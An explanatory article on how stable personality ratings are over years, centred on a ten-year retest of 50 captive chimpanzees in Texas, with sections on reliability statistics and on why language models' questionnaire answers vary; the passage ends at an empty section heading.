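# Long-term stability of personality ratings in animals and language models

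## Rank order, averages and measurement error

The long-term stability of a personality rating is how closely an individual's scores on a trait, such as sociability or aggressiveness, match when they are taken months or years apart. Psychologists have studied it mostly in people, who can fill in questionnaires about themselves. Primatologists have studied it in chimpanzees since the 1970s, using ratings by people who know the animals. More recently, researchers have begun giving personality questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

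Two assessments of the same subject rarely give exactly the same score. If a chimpanzee scores 5 for dominance and then 4 ten years later, it may have become less dominant, or it may be unchanged and have been rated by a stricter keeper. This matters because researchers often use old ratings to explain new results. Rawlings, Flynn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* that many studies of chimpanzee cognition rely on personality data several years older than the cognitive tests. To tell a change in the animal from a change in the measurement, researchers need a few statistics, all of which come from work on people.

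### Where the scores come from

*Developing individual differences in primate behavior* (von Borell, Weiss and Penke, 2019) describes three sources of data on the personality of monkeys and apes: questionnaires completed by people who know the animals well, counts of observed behaviour, and reactions to set tests, such as being shown a new object or an unfamiliar food. Long-term comparisons usually use questionnaires.

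For *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* (2017), Weiss, Wilson and colleagues asked 18 local field assistants in Tanzania, some of whom had followed the animals for decades, to score chimpanzees on 24 adjectives. Each adjective came with one or more sentences describing it in terms of chimpanzee behaviour, so that "helpful", for instance, meant willing to assist or cooperate with other chimpanzees. Scores ran from 1, for a total absence or negligible amount of the trait, to 7, for an extremely large amount. Raters were to judge each animal against typical chimpanzee behaviour and not discuss their scores with one another. Between two and nine people rated each animal.

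One field assistant accidentally rated the same chimpanzee twice, three days apart, and his two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 across the 24 adjectives. The chimpanzee's character is unlikely to have changed in three days, so the gap between 0.66 and 1 suggests how much noise one careful rater can add, though a single case proves little. Agreement between measurements taken this close together is called test-retest reliability.

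Researchers usually compare broad traits over time rather than single adjectives. They find groups of adjectives on which the same animals tend to score high or low, and average the ratings in each group to measure a trait. In people this procedure led to the "Big Five": neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Chimpanzee studies often find similar traits plus a separate one for dominance.

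Researchers can ask a language model to answer a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, which they cannot do with an animal. They can also collect text that the model has produced, in ordinary conversations or in set scenarios, and have a judge score it. The judge can be a person, but for large amounts of text it is often another language model, called a judge model. Questionnaire answers may have little to do with how the model writes about other topics. Scoring the text avoids that problem, but the scores then depend partly on the judge's habits, as they do when people rate chimpanzees. A judge model may also have changed between the two assessments.

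### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean several things. Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues (2016) examined these separately in *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, a study of 234 Spanish schoolchildren tested at about age 12 and again at 15. Each round of testing is called a wave.

Rank-order stability is how well individuals keep their positions relative to one another on a trait. If the chimpanzees in a colony rank the same from most to least sociable in two rounds of ratings, their rank order has held. Researchers usually report it as a correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the order is unchanged and 0 means the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones.

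Mean-level stability is whether a group's average score stays the same over time. Researchers usually measure a shift with Cohen's *d*, the change in the average divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals). This makes shifts comparable between questionnaires with different scales.

Individual stability is tested one subject at a time by looking for reliable change, which is a change in the subject's score larger than expected from measurement error alone.

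Structural stability is whether the same questions still group together into the same traits. Suppose "bold" went with "dominant" at the first wave and with "playful" at the second. The average of the dominance adjectives would then be a mixture of different things at the two waves, and subtracting one from the other would mean very little. For this reason Ibáñez and colleagues describe structure as the basic step before any other comparison. They measured it with a congruence coefficient, where 1 is an identical grouping. Four of their five traits came out between 0.91 and 0.94 from age 12 to 15, while openness reached only 0.85, which they read as a replication with some problems. (A stricter requirement, measurement invariance, is that the same score means the same level of the trait at both assessments.)

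They also looked at a fifth type, the ordering of traits within one person, such as being more agreeable than conscientious. Animal studies cover it less often.

Rank order and averages can change independently. Adding one point to every animal's score raises the average by one but leaves the correlation between the old and new scores at exactly 1, while shuffling the scores among the animals sharply lowers the correlation without changing the average. This independence also appears in real data. Abbiati and Cerutti (2023), in *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, followed medical students in Geneva through a six-year course. In the first and last years, 244 of them completed the same 60-item questionnaire, which scored each trait from 0 to 48.

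| Trait | Average, year 1 | Average, year 6 | Rank-order correlation | Shift in average (*d*) | Reliable decrease | Reliable increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 20.8 | 18.5 | 0.57 | −0.29 | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| Extraversion | 30.7 | 30.9 | 0.55 | +0.04 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Openness | 30.4 | 30.2 | 0.62 | −0.03 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Agreeableness | 29.4 | 33.0 | 0.50 | +0.72 | 1.2% | 14.3% |
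| Conscientiousness | 35.3 | 33.9 | 0.58 | −0.25 | 13.1% | 7.4% |

Traits with similar correlations over time can differ widely in how much their averages change. Among the students, the correlations for agreeableness and extraversion were 0.50 and 0.55, but average agreeableness rose by 0.72 of a standard deviation while average extraversion barely moved. Among the Spanish children, the correlations for conscientiousness and extraversion were 0.45 and 0.47, but average conscientiousness fell by 0.81 of a standard deviation between ages 12 and 15 while average extraversion stayed about level.

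Abbiati and Cerutti conclude that the students' traits were mostly stable, partly because the average shift was only a quarter of a standard deviation. That figure averages over the five traits, so it doesn't show how much the least stable trait changed. The correlations were also lower over a longer interval. Across the five traits, they averaged 0.68 and 0.69 over the two three-year halves of the course, but 0.56 over the full six years, so a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing the interval it covers.

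### Agreement between raters

The standard account of error in psychological testing treats each observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. Reliability is then the share of the differences between subjects that comes from their true scores:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) illustrate the reliability formula with six imaginary patients whose spinal movement a clinician measures from X-rays. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 ÷ (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43, and more than half of the measured variation between patients is error.

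Outside such an example, nobody knows the true scores, but researchers can have several people rate the same animals and estimate how much of the variation the raters share. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the usual measure of inter-rater reliability, does this. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark divide a rating into four parts: the overall average, the subject's deviation from it, the rater's general leniency or severity, and a remainder that combines whatever is peculiar to this rater's view of this subject with chance.

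Two versions turn up constantly in animal studies. Write S for the variance between subjects and E for the variance of the remainder:

ICC(3,1) = S ÷ (S + E)

ICC(3,*k*) = S ÷ (S + E ÷ *k*)

ICC(3,1) is the reliability of a single rater's scores. ICC(3,*k*) is the reliability of the average over all *k* raters, and it is higher because raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If S is 0.4 and E is 0.6, one rater has a reliability of 0.40 and the average of eight such raters has a reliability of 0.84. The Spearman–Brown formula, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), gives the same result, where *r* is the single-rater reliability. *A standard for test reliability in group research* (Ellis, 2012) gives this formula for adding raters, items or retests.

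Koo and Li suggest calling reliability values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. By this scale, the eight imaginary raters have poor reliability individually and good reliability when their ratings are averaged. A study that uses the average of all eight should go by the 0.84, and one that relies on a single keeper's form should go by the 0.40.

Careful raters can still produce a low ICC when the animals are much alike, because the raters then have little variation to agree about. The 3 in the name means that the calculation treats the raters in the study as the only ones of interest, so strictly the result does not carry over to other raters. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, make that assumption. Their objection has some force for ratings ten years apart, since the keepers at the second wave are often different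 people.

Both formulas also leave out differences in leniency between raters. Suppose one keeper gives four chimpanzees 3, 4, 5 and 6 for dominance and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The keepers agree perfectly on rank order, and ICC(3,1) is 1. The "absolute agreement" version of the statistic, which counts leniency as error, gives 0.77. If the first keeper had done all the ratings in 2006 and the second had done them all in 2016, rank order would look perfectly stable and average dominance would appear to have dropped by a full point, even though no chimpanzee had changed. High inter-rater reliability within each wave would not rule out this error.

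Researchers sometimes also measure rank-order stability with an ICC across waves, treating the two occasions as two raters. When the ratings have similar spread at both waves, ICC(3,1) is close to the ordinary correlation, whereas ICC(3,*k*) gives the reliability of the average of the two waves. A correlation of 0.50 then becomes an ICC(3,*k*) of 0.67, so the two should not be compared directly.

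### Why noise caps a correlation over time

Random error makes a trait look less stable than it is. Chance pushes some animals up the order and others down at each wave, and it pushes different ones each time. The size of the effect follows from Spearman's attenuation formula, which Ellis gives for any two measurements. For one trait at two waves it reads:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability at wave 1 × reliability at wave 2)

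Unrelated measurement errors increase the standard deviation of each set of scores but, on average, leave the covariance between the sets unchanged. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so these errors bring it closer to zero.

Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation should not exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, that limit is about 0.75, even if every member of the group kept exactly the same rank. Dividing an observed correlation by this square root gives an estimate of the true one. In *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments*, a clinical study, an observed correlation of 0.50 with the same two reliabilities implies a true correlation of 0.67.

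Measurement error matters quite a lot for the medical students. Abbiati and Cerutti report internal reliabilities (how closely the items for one trait correlate) between 0.61 and 0.82, with agreeableness and extraversion among the less reliable traits. If agreeableness had a reliability of 0.61 at both waves, its correlation of 0.50 between waves would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.82. If its reliability were 0.82, the true correlation would be about 0.61. The published correlation could therefore come from a group that largely kept its order or from one that reshuffled a fair amount.

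Correcting correlations in this way gives unstable results. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports simulations in which the true correlation was 0.80 but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. Ellis notes that the most common estimate of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, is generally a lower bound, so dividing by it can make the corrected correlation too high. The formula is more useful for showing that measurement error may have lowered a correlation than for estimating its true value.

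The ceiling that measurement error sets on a correlation also assumes that the errors at the two waves are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same keeper rates the same chimpanzee twice. A keeper who mistook the animal's fear of strangers for aggression the first time will probably do so again. The repeated error then counts as stability and can push the correlation above the ceiling. Using the same rater at both waves may therefore overstate stability, while using different raters tends to understate it.

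Random error affects averages less than rank order, since overestimates and underestimates cancel out across a group. It still shrinks the standardised shift in an average, because it inflates the standard deviation in the denominator. According to Ellis, the standardised difference between two groups is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true difference of 0.80 shows up as 0.40 when reliability is 0.25.

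### Change in a single individual

For one animal there is no group to average over, and the question becomes how big a difference has to be before it is worth believing. The reliable change index answers it by dividing the difference between two scores by the standard error of that difference, the spread of differences that measurement error alone would create. The calculation, as *suddengains*, a paper on software for tracking patients through therapy, sets it out from earlier work by Jacobson and Truax, has three steps:

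standard error of one score = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

standard error of the difference = √(2 × standard error of one score²)

reliable change index = (second score − first score) ÷ standard error of the difference

An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change, because measurement error alone would produce a value that extreme only about 5% of the time.

In a hypothetical colony of chimpanzees, dominance scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.75. The standard error is therefore 0.5 for one score and 0.71 for the difference between two. A chimpanzee whose score rises from 4.0 to 5.0 has a reliable change index of 1.41, so the rise could easily be noise. A rise from 4.0 to 5.5 gives an index of 2.12, which exceeds the threshold for reliable change. If more raters increased the reliability to 0.91, the standard error of the difference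 would drop to 0.42, and the one-point rise would also exceed the threshold, with an index of 2.36. Researchers also disagree about whether to use test-retest reliability or internal consistency in the formula, and this choice alone can determine whether an individual's change counts as reliable.

About 5% of subjects who have not changed will pass a test for reliable change by chance, half of them upwards and half downwards, so the share of "changers" in a group is meaningful only when compared with that 5%. Among the Geneva students, 4.5% changed reliably in openness, about what chance would produce. In neuroticism, 25.8% changed reliably, far more than chance would produce, with 18.8% of students falling and 7.0% rising. The modest drop in the group average does not reveal the students who rose.

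Agreeableness had by far the largest shift in the average, yet 84.4% of students showed no reliable change on it. Many small rises, each too small to distinguish from one person's measurement error, can add up to a clear shift in the average of 244 people. The reliable change index therefore misses slow change that a whole group shares. It can also indicate change where there is none, because it allows only for random error. If every keeper at the second wave rates the animals a point and a half lower than the keepers at the first did, most of the colony will show reliable change.

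### What makes a language model's answers vary

A language model can give different answers to the same question, such as "Are you talkative?" At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text (a word or part of a word), and the software around it picks one, which is called sampling. If the model gives "4" a probability of 60%, "5" a probability of 30% and "3" a probability of 10% for a certain item, two identical requests can return a 4 and a 5 even though the model has not changed.

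A setting called temperature controls how often the model gives less likely answers. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely answer, here the 4. A model at temperature 0 can therefore look perfectly consistent even when its underlying probabilities are quite spread out. The seed is the number that starts the random draws. Reusing a seed should reproduce the same answers, though differences in hardware or in how a server groups requests can still change them.

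Other differences come from the text the model is given. Operators usually supply a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and "you are a cheerful assistant" will probably change an extraversion score. The model also computes each answer from all the preceding text, so when a researcher asks sixty items in one conversation, the early answers become part of the input for the later ones. Researchers therefore often use separate runs, each a complete administration of the questionnaire, started afresh.

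Variation between runs under identical conditions is a language model's closest equivalent to test-retest error. Averaging over many runs reduces it, much as averaging ratings from more keepers reduces error in chimpanzees' scores. Averaging doesn't reduce any other variation, so a thousand runs under one system prompt give a very precise score for the model under that prompt but don't show how it would score under another.

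Rank order can only be measured in a group, not in a single model. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that models express, therefore has a model play a population of characters and checks whether the characters keep their order on a given value. It compares their order between each pair of five contexts and averages the results, where a psychologist would compare two points in time. A high "rank-order stability" from such a study describes consistency between settings and is not evidence about change over months or years.

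Language models change between versions rather than with age. A version is a released, fixed state of a model, and if its developer keeps it available with the same settings, the probabilities behind its answers will be the same in ten years. An update replaces one version with another, sometimes under the same product name, so users may not notice. The new version may share most of its training with the old one or very little, and developers do not always publish which. Giving both versions the same questionnaire may therefore not be equivalent to rating the same chimpanzee twice.

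## Fifty captive chimpanzees rated ten years apart

A chimpanzee is certainly the same individual ten years later, but a language model may not be after an update. Rawlings and colleagues compared two sets of personality ratings of 50 chimpanzees, 25 of them male, at the National Center for Chimpanzee Care in Bastrop, Texas. Staff completed the first between April 2006 and December 2008 and the second between September 2015 and December 2016, using the same questionnaire each time.

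The chimpanzees' circumstances changed a good deal between the two waves. Their average age rose from 18 to 28. At the first wave 26 were adults, 20 were adolescents and four were juveniles, and by the second all were adults. They lived in nine groups of 3 to 14 animals at first and in six groups of 8 to 10 later, when each had on average four or five new groupmates. Many had also moved to new enclosures. Seventeen staff members rated the animals in the first wave and eight in the second, but only four did so in both.

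### The questionnaire

The staff scored each chimpanzee from 1 to 7 on 40 adjectives. All of them had worked with the animals daily for at least six months, and their instructions were to judge typical behaviour rather than recent incidents and not to discuss their scores. Earlier research at the centre had sorted the adjectives into six traits:

- Dominance (eight adjectives): bold, dominant and relaxed, and not anxious, cautious, dependent, fearful or timid.
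- Reactivity, in full "reactivity/undependability" (16 adjectives): aggressive, impulsive, jealous, irritable, manipulative and similar terms, and not calm.
- Extraversion (six adjectives): active, affiliative, playful and sexual, and not depressed or solitary.
- Openness (six adjectives): curious, intelligent, inventive, persistent, friendly and oriented towards humans.
- Agreeableness (two adjectives): considerate and protective.
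- Methodical (two adjectives): methodical and self-caring.

A high dominance score describes a confident animal, not necessarily the highest-ranking one. At the first wave, researchers compared the ratings with separate observations of behaviour and found that animals with high dominance scores were more aggressive, displayed more and submitted less. The second wave had no such check. Rawlings and colleagues also used the first-wave grouping of adjectives to calculate scores at both waves, so they assumed structural stability and did not test it.

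### Changes in the averages

Three of the six averages changed by more than chance would easily explain. Reactivity and agreeableness fell, and dominance rose.

| Trait | Average, 2006–2008 | Average, 2015–2016 | Change | Change in males | Change in females | Shift in average (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | 3.90 | 3.33 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.62 | −1.05 |
| Dominance | 4.19 | 4.64 | +0.45 | +0.53 | +0.38 | +0.67 |
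| Agreeableness | 4.32 | 4.11 | −0.21 | −0.48 | +0.05 | −0.37 |
| Extraversion | 4.77 | 4.69 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Methodical | 4.65 | 4.61 | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| Openness | 4.73 | 4.75 | +0.02 | −0.16 | +0.20 | +0.04 |

The colony's averages in the table, and the standard deviations behind *d*, come from Rawlings's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Establishing predictors of learning strategies*, which contains an earlier version of the study. The published paper appears to have two misprints. It gives the standard deviation of dominance at the second wave as 0.47, but the accepted manuscript by Rawlings and colleagues gives 0.76. The larger figure must be right, because the standard deviations were 0.51 for males and 0.80 for females, and the two sexes had different averages. The paper also gives the second-wave average for methodical as 4.51, which is lower than the averages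 for both males (4.54) and females (4.70).

Males scored higher than females on dominance and extraversion at both waves, and dominance rose in both sexes. Agreeableness fell only in males. Openness fell in males and rose in females, and the difference between these changes was statistically significant, although neither change was significant by itself. Rawlings and colleagues later write that males "significantly declined in openness", but their test of that decline fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.056).

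### Rank order and its ceiling

Rawlings and colleagues measured rank-order stability by calculating an ICC(3,*k*) between the two waves for each trait. Values ranged from 0.493 for methodical to 0.854 for dominance. They conclude that rank order was strongly stable for dominance and poorly to moderately stable for the other traits.

An ICC(3,*k*) is higher than the ordinary correlation between two waves. If *k* is 2, for the two waves, the single-wave value is ICC ÷ (2 − ICC), which is 0.75 for dominance. The paper does not state *k*, but its other figures make it possible to check. For two waves:

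ICC(3,1) = 1 − variance of the individual changes ÷ (variance at wave 1 + variance at wave 2)

The variance of the dominance scores was 0.35 at the first wave and 0.57 at the second. The test of the average rise implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.48, or a variance of about 0.23. ICC(3,1) is then 1 − 0.23 ÷ 0.92, or 0.75, and the matching ICC(3,*k*) with *k* = 2 is 0.855, almost exactly the published 0.854. Rawlings's thesis supports the same interpretation, since its ordinary rank correlations for the same animals, 0.783 for dominance and 0.371 for methodical, are close to the single-wave values of 0.75 and 0.33.

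The averaged dominance ratings had a reliability of 0.64 at the first wave and 0.84 at the second, so measurement error sets a ceiling of √(0.64 × 0.84), or 0.73, on the correlation between waves. The observed correlation of 0.75 is slightly above that ceiling. The corrected values below are the single-wave values divided by their ceilings.

| Trait | Published ICC(3,*k*) | Single-wave value | Ceiling | Corrected value |
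|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.854 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Extraversion | 0.712 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Reactivity | 0.661 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Openness | 0.596 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Agreeableness | 0.535 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Methodical | 0.493 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The chimpanzees' ranking on dominance may hardly have changed in ten years. After the correction, methodical goes from the least stable trait to one of the most stable, because the scores from its two adjectives were so unreliable that even a perfectly stable trait would have produced a correlation of only 0.38. The animals seem to have changed rank somewhat on agreeableness and openness, which have correlations of about 0.60.

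These corrected values are rough. With 50 animals, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 0.85 for a single-wave value of 0.75, and about 0.05 to 0.55 for the methodical value of 0.33. Dividing the methodical interval by its ceiling gives a range from 0.14 to well over 1, so the study provides almost no information about the long-term stability of that trait.

Four people rated the chimpanzees in both waves, making up half of the second group, and they may also have raised the figures by repeating their mistakes. The new raters were not fully independent either, since they worked with colleagues who had known the animals for years and could learn an animal's reputation without discussing the scores. This seems especially likely for dominance, because staff who feed and move chimpanzees every day have practical reasons to know which ones are bold and which are timid.

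### Who rated which animals

Rawlings and colleagues also calculated rank-order stability separately for 14 chimpanzees that had the same raters at both waves and 36 that had different raters. This conflicts with their statement that all the raters rated all 50 chimpanzees. If that were true, every chimpanzee would have had the same 17 raters at the first wave and the same eight at the second, so they could not have divided the chimpanzees this way.

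The reliabilities for the first wave suggest that each animal had only a few raters. A single rater's dominance scores had a reliability of 0.48. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the scores of 17 such raters would give 0.94, and averaging the scores of two would give 0.65. The published figure is 0.64. The reliabilities for the other five traits also imply about two raters per animal, or slightly fewer. *The Role of Serotonergic Gene Methylation in Regulating Anxiety-Related Personality Traits*, which draws on the same round of ratings, reports that the 17 staff felt confident they knew the animals well enough to judge them, which would make sense if staff rated only the animals they knew. Rawlings and colleagues omit the statement that everyone rated every animal from the description that accompanies their data. The statement is most likely wrong, at least for the first wave.

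The second-wave reliabilities are harder to explain. Getting from the single-rater figure to the averaged one would take about two raters for agreeableness, seven for dominance and 15 for reactivity, but only eight people rated the animals. The implied numbers of raters are close to the numbers of adjectives in each trait (two, eight and 16), so the published figures may measure agreement among the adjectives within a trait rather than among the raters. In that case the true ceilings are uncertain. The conclusion about dominance still holds, because the first wave limits the correlation on its own. Even if the second-wave ratings had been perfectly reliable, the ceiling would be √0.64, or 0.80, and the corrected correlation would be 0.93. The same calculation gives 0.51 for agreeableness.

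The comparison between the two sets of animals gives a mixed result:

| Trait | Same raters (14 animals) | Different raters (36 animals) |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical | 0.515 | 0.025 |
| Agreeableness | 0.551 | 0.309 |
| Reactivity | 0.631 | 0.559 |
| Dominance | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| Extraversion | 0.479 | 0.589 |
| Openness | 0.493 | 0.824 |

Rawlings and colleagues write that stability was higher with the same raters for four of the six traits, but their figures show this for only three. If raters repeating their own mistakes had strongly inflated the results, the same-rater column should be consistently higher. But 14 animals are too few to show much. A single-wave value of 0.35 from a group that small is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.7, and even the largest gaps in the table, for methodical and openness, could be chance.

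The dominance figures are also hard to reconcile with the result for the whole colony, since both sets of animals scored well below the 0.854 for all 50. The 14 animals could have differed greatly from the other 36 in average dominance, but the gap would have to be more than two and a half times the standard deviation within each set, far larger than the gap between males and females. The figures for the two sets could also have come from fewer ratings per animal and so contained more noise. Either way, the colony-wide figure is the better basis for judging the stability of dominance, and the comparison of raters doesn't show how much changing raters matters.

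### Reliable change in individuals

Only nine of the 50 chimpanzees (18%) showed a reliable change in dominance, even though the average rose by 0.45 points.

| Trait | Reliable increase | Reliable decrease | No reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | 2% | 56% | 42% |
| Dominance | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| Openness | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Agreeableness | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Methodical | 4% | 2% | 94% |
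| Extraversion | 2% | 0% | 98% |

This is because the threshold is large. With the standard deviation and reliability from the second wave, a chimpanzee's dominance score has to change by about 0.84 points to count as a reliable change, and the average rise was only about half that. The test of the average implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.48 around the average rise. With that spread, about 21% of the animals would pass the threshold upwards and almost none downwards, close to the published 18% and 0%. As with agreeableness among the Geneva students, a modest rise in nearly all the animals would be enough to explain the average.

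Nine chimpanzees (18%) changed reliably in dominance, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and all nine changed in the same direction. Nine also changed reliably in openness, but five rose and four fell, so the average hardly moved. Extraversion and methodical had about as many reliable changes as chance would produce, or fewer.

Reactivity was the only trait on which most animals changed reliably. Of the 28 that fell, half were male and half female. Rawlings and colleagues suggest that traits such as excitability and impulsiveness may change more than others as chimpanzees grow up. But the threshold for a reliable change was also much lower for reactivity than for the other traits. With a second-wave reliability of 0.90, it was about 0.53 points, slightly less than the average fall of 0.57. That reliability is doubtful, since eight raters with the published single-rater value of 0.37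 would reach only 0.82. If the formula used the first wave's standard deviation and its reliability of 0.61, the threshold would be about 0.82 points, and roughly a third of the animals would pass it instead of 58%. The average clearly fell, but whether most individuals changed reliably depends on which reliability goes into the formula.

In his thesis, Rawlings also counted how many places each chimpanzee moved in the rank order between the two ratings. On dominance, 28 of the 50 were within five places of their first position, and the average move was seven places. On methodical, 12 were within five places, and the average move was almost 13. If the second order had been random, about 10 would have been within five places, and the average move would have been nearly 17. Some of this movement comes from noise in the ratings, so a chimpanzee that moved 13 places on methodical may not have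 changed at all.

### Two earlier retests

Two earlier studies had also rated some captive chimpanzees twice. *Aping humans* (King, Weiss and Sisco, 2008) compares chimpanzees of different ages, using ratings of 202 animals on 43 adjectives. It also includes second ratings of 51 of the animals, taken on average 6.8 years after the first. *Subjective assessment of chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) personality* (Dutton, 2008) reports ratings of 75 chimpanzees from seven zoos on 46 items, with second ratings of 23 of them three years later.

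Rawlings and colleagues report higher stability than King and colleagues did in 2008 for dominance (0.85 against 0.74), extraversion (0.71 against 0.48), reactivity (0.66 against 0.51 for conscientiousness, its nearest equivalent) and agreeableness (0.54 against 0.39), but lower stability for openness (0.60 against 0.70). They call both sets "correlation coefficients", but their own are ICC(3,*k*) values, which describe averages over two waves. If the 2008 figures are ordinary correlations, they should be compared with the single-wave values from Rawlings and colleagues, which are 0.75 for dominance, 0.55 for extraversion, 0.49 for reactivity and 0.37 for agreeableness. These are much closer to the 2008 figures than the values used in the paper's comparison. Only openness differs a lot, at 0.42 against 0.70. If the 2008 figures are also averages over two waves, their single-wave equivalents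 are lower too, and dominance in that study falls to 0.59.

Dominance had the highest value in both studies, and agreeableness had the lowest of the five traits they share. The studies used different questionnaires at different sites, so this agreement is some evidence that the ranking of the traits is not specific to one colony. The ranking may still come partly from how the traits were rated. In Texas, agreeableness had two adjectives and dominance had eight, and averaging more adjectives removes more noise.

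Dutton found strong correlations over three years for most single adjectives, but weaker ones for "persistent", "adaptable", "avoids aggression", "moody", "socially withdrawn" and "fearful". The interval was much shorter than in the other two studies, which should favour stability, but single adjectives are noisier than averages over several. "Fearful" is one of the eight adjectives in the Texas dominance score, so a trait can be stable overall even if one of its adjectives is not.

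### Maturation, new companions or new raters

The rise in dominance in the Texas colony has at least three possible explanations. The chimpanzees may have become more confident as they grew older, their new groups may have suited them better, or the new raters may have given higher scores to animals that had not changed.

King and colleagues favour maturation as the general explanation for age differences in chimpanzee personality. In their comparison of age groups, older chimpanzees were less extraverted and open and more agreeable and conscientious, as older people tend to be. After they adjusted for chimpanzees' faster development, the average size of the change was almost the same in the two species. In *Great Ape Origins of Personality Maturation and Sex Differences*, Weiss and King (2015) asked whether social life might explain this similarity, since chimpanzees, like people, compete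 for status and cooperate in groups. They compared the same 202 chimpanzees with 174 orangutans, which are semi-solitary. Extraversion and neuroticism were lower in older animals of both species, which fits a biological explanation. Agreeableness was higher in older chimpanzees but lower in older orangutans, which fits that explanation less well, though the questionnaires defined the trait differently for the two species. Male chimpanzees also kept high dominance scores into old age.

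These comparisons mostly used single ratings of animals of different ages, so they can't show that any one animal changed. Old and young chimpanzees may have grown up under different conditions, and bolder animals may live longer or die earlier. Following the same animals avoids both problems. Rawlings and colleagues did this, expecting dominance to rise, extraversion to fall, and agreeableness to rise in females but not in males. Dominance rose, but extraversion stayed about level, and agreeableness fell in males and barely changed in females. In the retest of 51 animals from 2008, conscientiousness fell somewhat, although older animals had scored higher on it than younger ones in the wider sample.

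About half of the Texas chimpanzees entered adulthood between the waves, and dominance could be expected to rise during adolescence. If growing up explained the whole rise, it should be concentrated in the 24 animals that were juveniles or adolescents at the first wave. Rawlings and colleagues found no significant difference between age classes on any trait, though they warned that the groups were small. The spread of the changes also indicates that at least part of the rise must have come from animals that were already adults in 2006. If the 26 adults had stayed the same, the 24 younger animals would have had to gain about 0.94 points each, and that difference alone would give the changes a standard deviation of 0.47. The actual figure was about 0.48, which would leave almost no room for the measurement error that the ratings clearly contained.

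New companions could also have affected adults. The 50 chimpanzees made up an average of 48% of their groups at the first wave and all of their six groups by the second, so many of their former companions had died or moved elsewhere. If those companions were older and higher-ranking, the remaining animals may have become bolder once they were gone, but the paper has no information about the rank of the animals that left. A temporary disturbance after a move is less likely to be the cause. Rawlings and colleagues cite research in which primate groups began to settle within a year of such changes, and the Texas groups had seen no major changes for several years before the second wave.

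The new raters are the hardest explanation to rule out. More lenient raters at the second wave would have raised every score without changing the rank order. Dominance nearly fits this pattern. It rose in both sexes, showed no clear difference between age classes and kept its rank order about as well as the ceiling allows. Reactivity also changed by similar amounts in both sexes, though it fell and its rank order held less well. ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*) exclude differences in leniency, so the published reliabilities can't test this explanation. Comparing the average scores that the four shared raters gave at the two waves would test it, but the paper separates same and different raters only when analysing rank order.

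Some evidence suggests that the raters don't explain all of the change. As Rawlings and colleagues note, dominance rose more in males than in females in both earlier retests, which used different raters and different animals, mostly in zoos. There is no reason to expect a change in leniency at one site to match the pattern at another. The Texas males also gained more than the females (0.53 points against 0.38), though the difference was not significant. It therefore seems likely that dominance does increase with age, at least in males, but how much of the 0.45-point rise this explains is unknown. The evidence for a real fall in reactivity is weaker. Rawlings and colleagues did not predict it, and the decline in conscientiousness in the 2008 retest suggests, if anything, the opposite, since impulsive and irritable animals score low on conscientiousness.

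Stricter raters alone would not easily explain the change in male agreeableness, because they would have lowered females' scores as well. But the new raters may have seen males differently, and the agreeableness score rests on just two adjectives. Two waves of ratings cannot separate these possibilities, because all the animals aged, changed groups and got new raters over the same ten years. A third wave, or a repeat of the behavioural observations from the first wave, would have helped.

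Rawlings and colleagues advise collecting new ratings where possible when studying how personality relates to cognitive performance. The case for new ratings is strongest for openness, which researchers have linked to problem-solving and to taking part in tests. With a true correlation of about 0.60 over ten years, an old openness score would account for only about a third of the present variation between animals, even with error-free ratings. For dominance, adding raters would probably improve the data more than repeating the ratings.

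## Chimpanzees assessed decades apart with different instruments

The Texas staff filled in the same questionnaire at both waves. Over longer intervals, researchers often have to compare different instruments, because the early data were collected with whatever method was in use at the time. *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates* covers 69 studies of primate personality. Trait ratings were the most common method, but 36% of the studies used counts of behaviour and 39% used set tests. Two studies have compared assessments of the same chimpanzees made with different instruments, one after 37 years and the other after 25.

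### Gombe in 1973 and 2010

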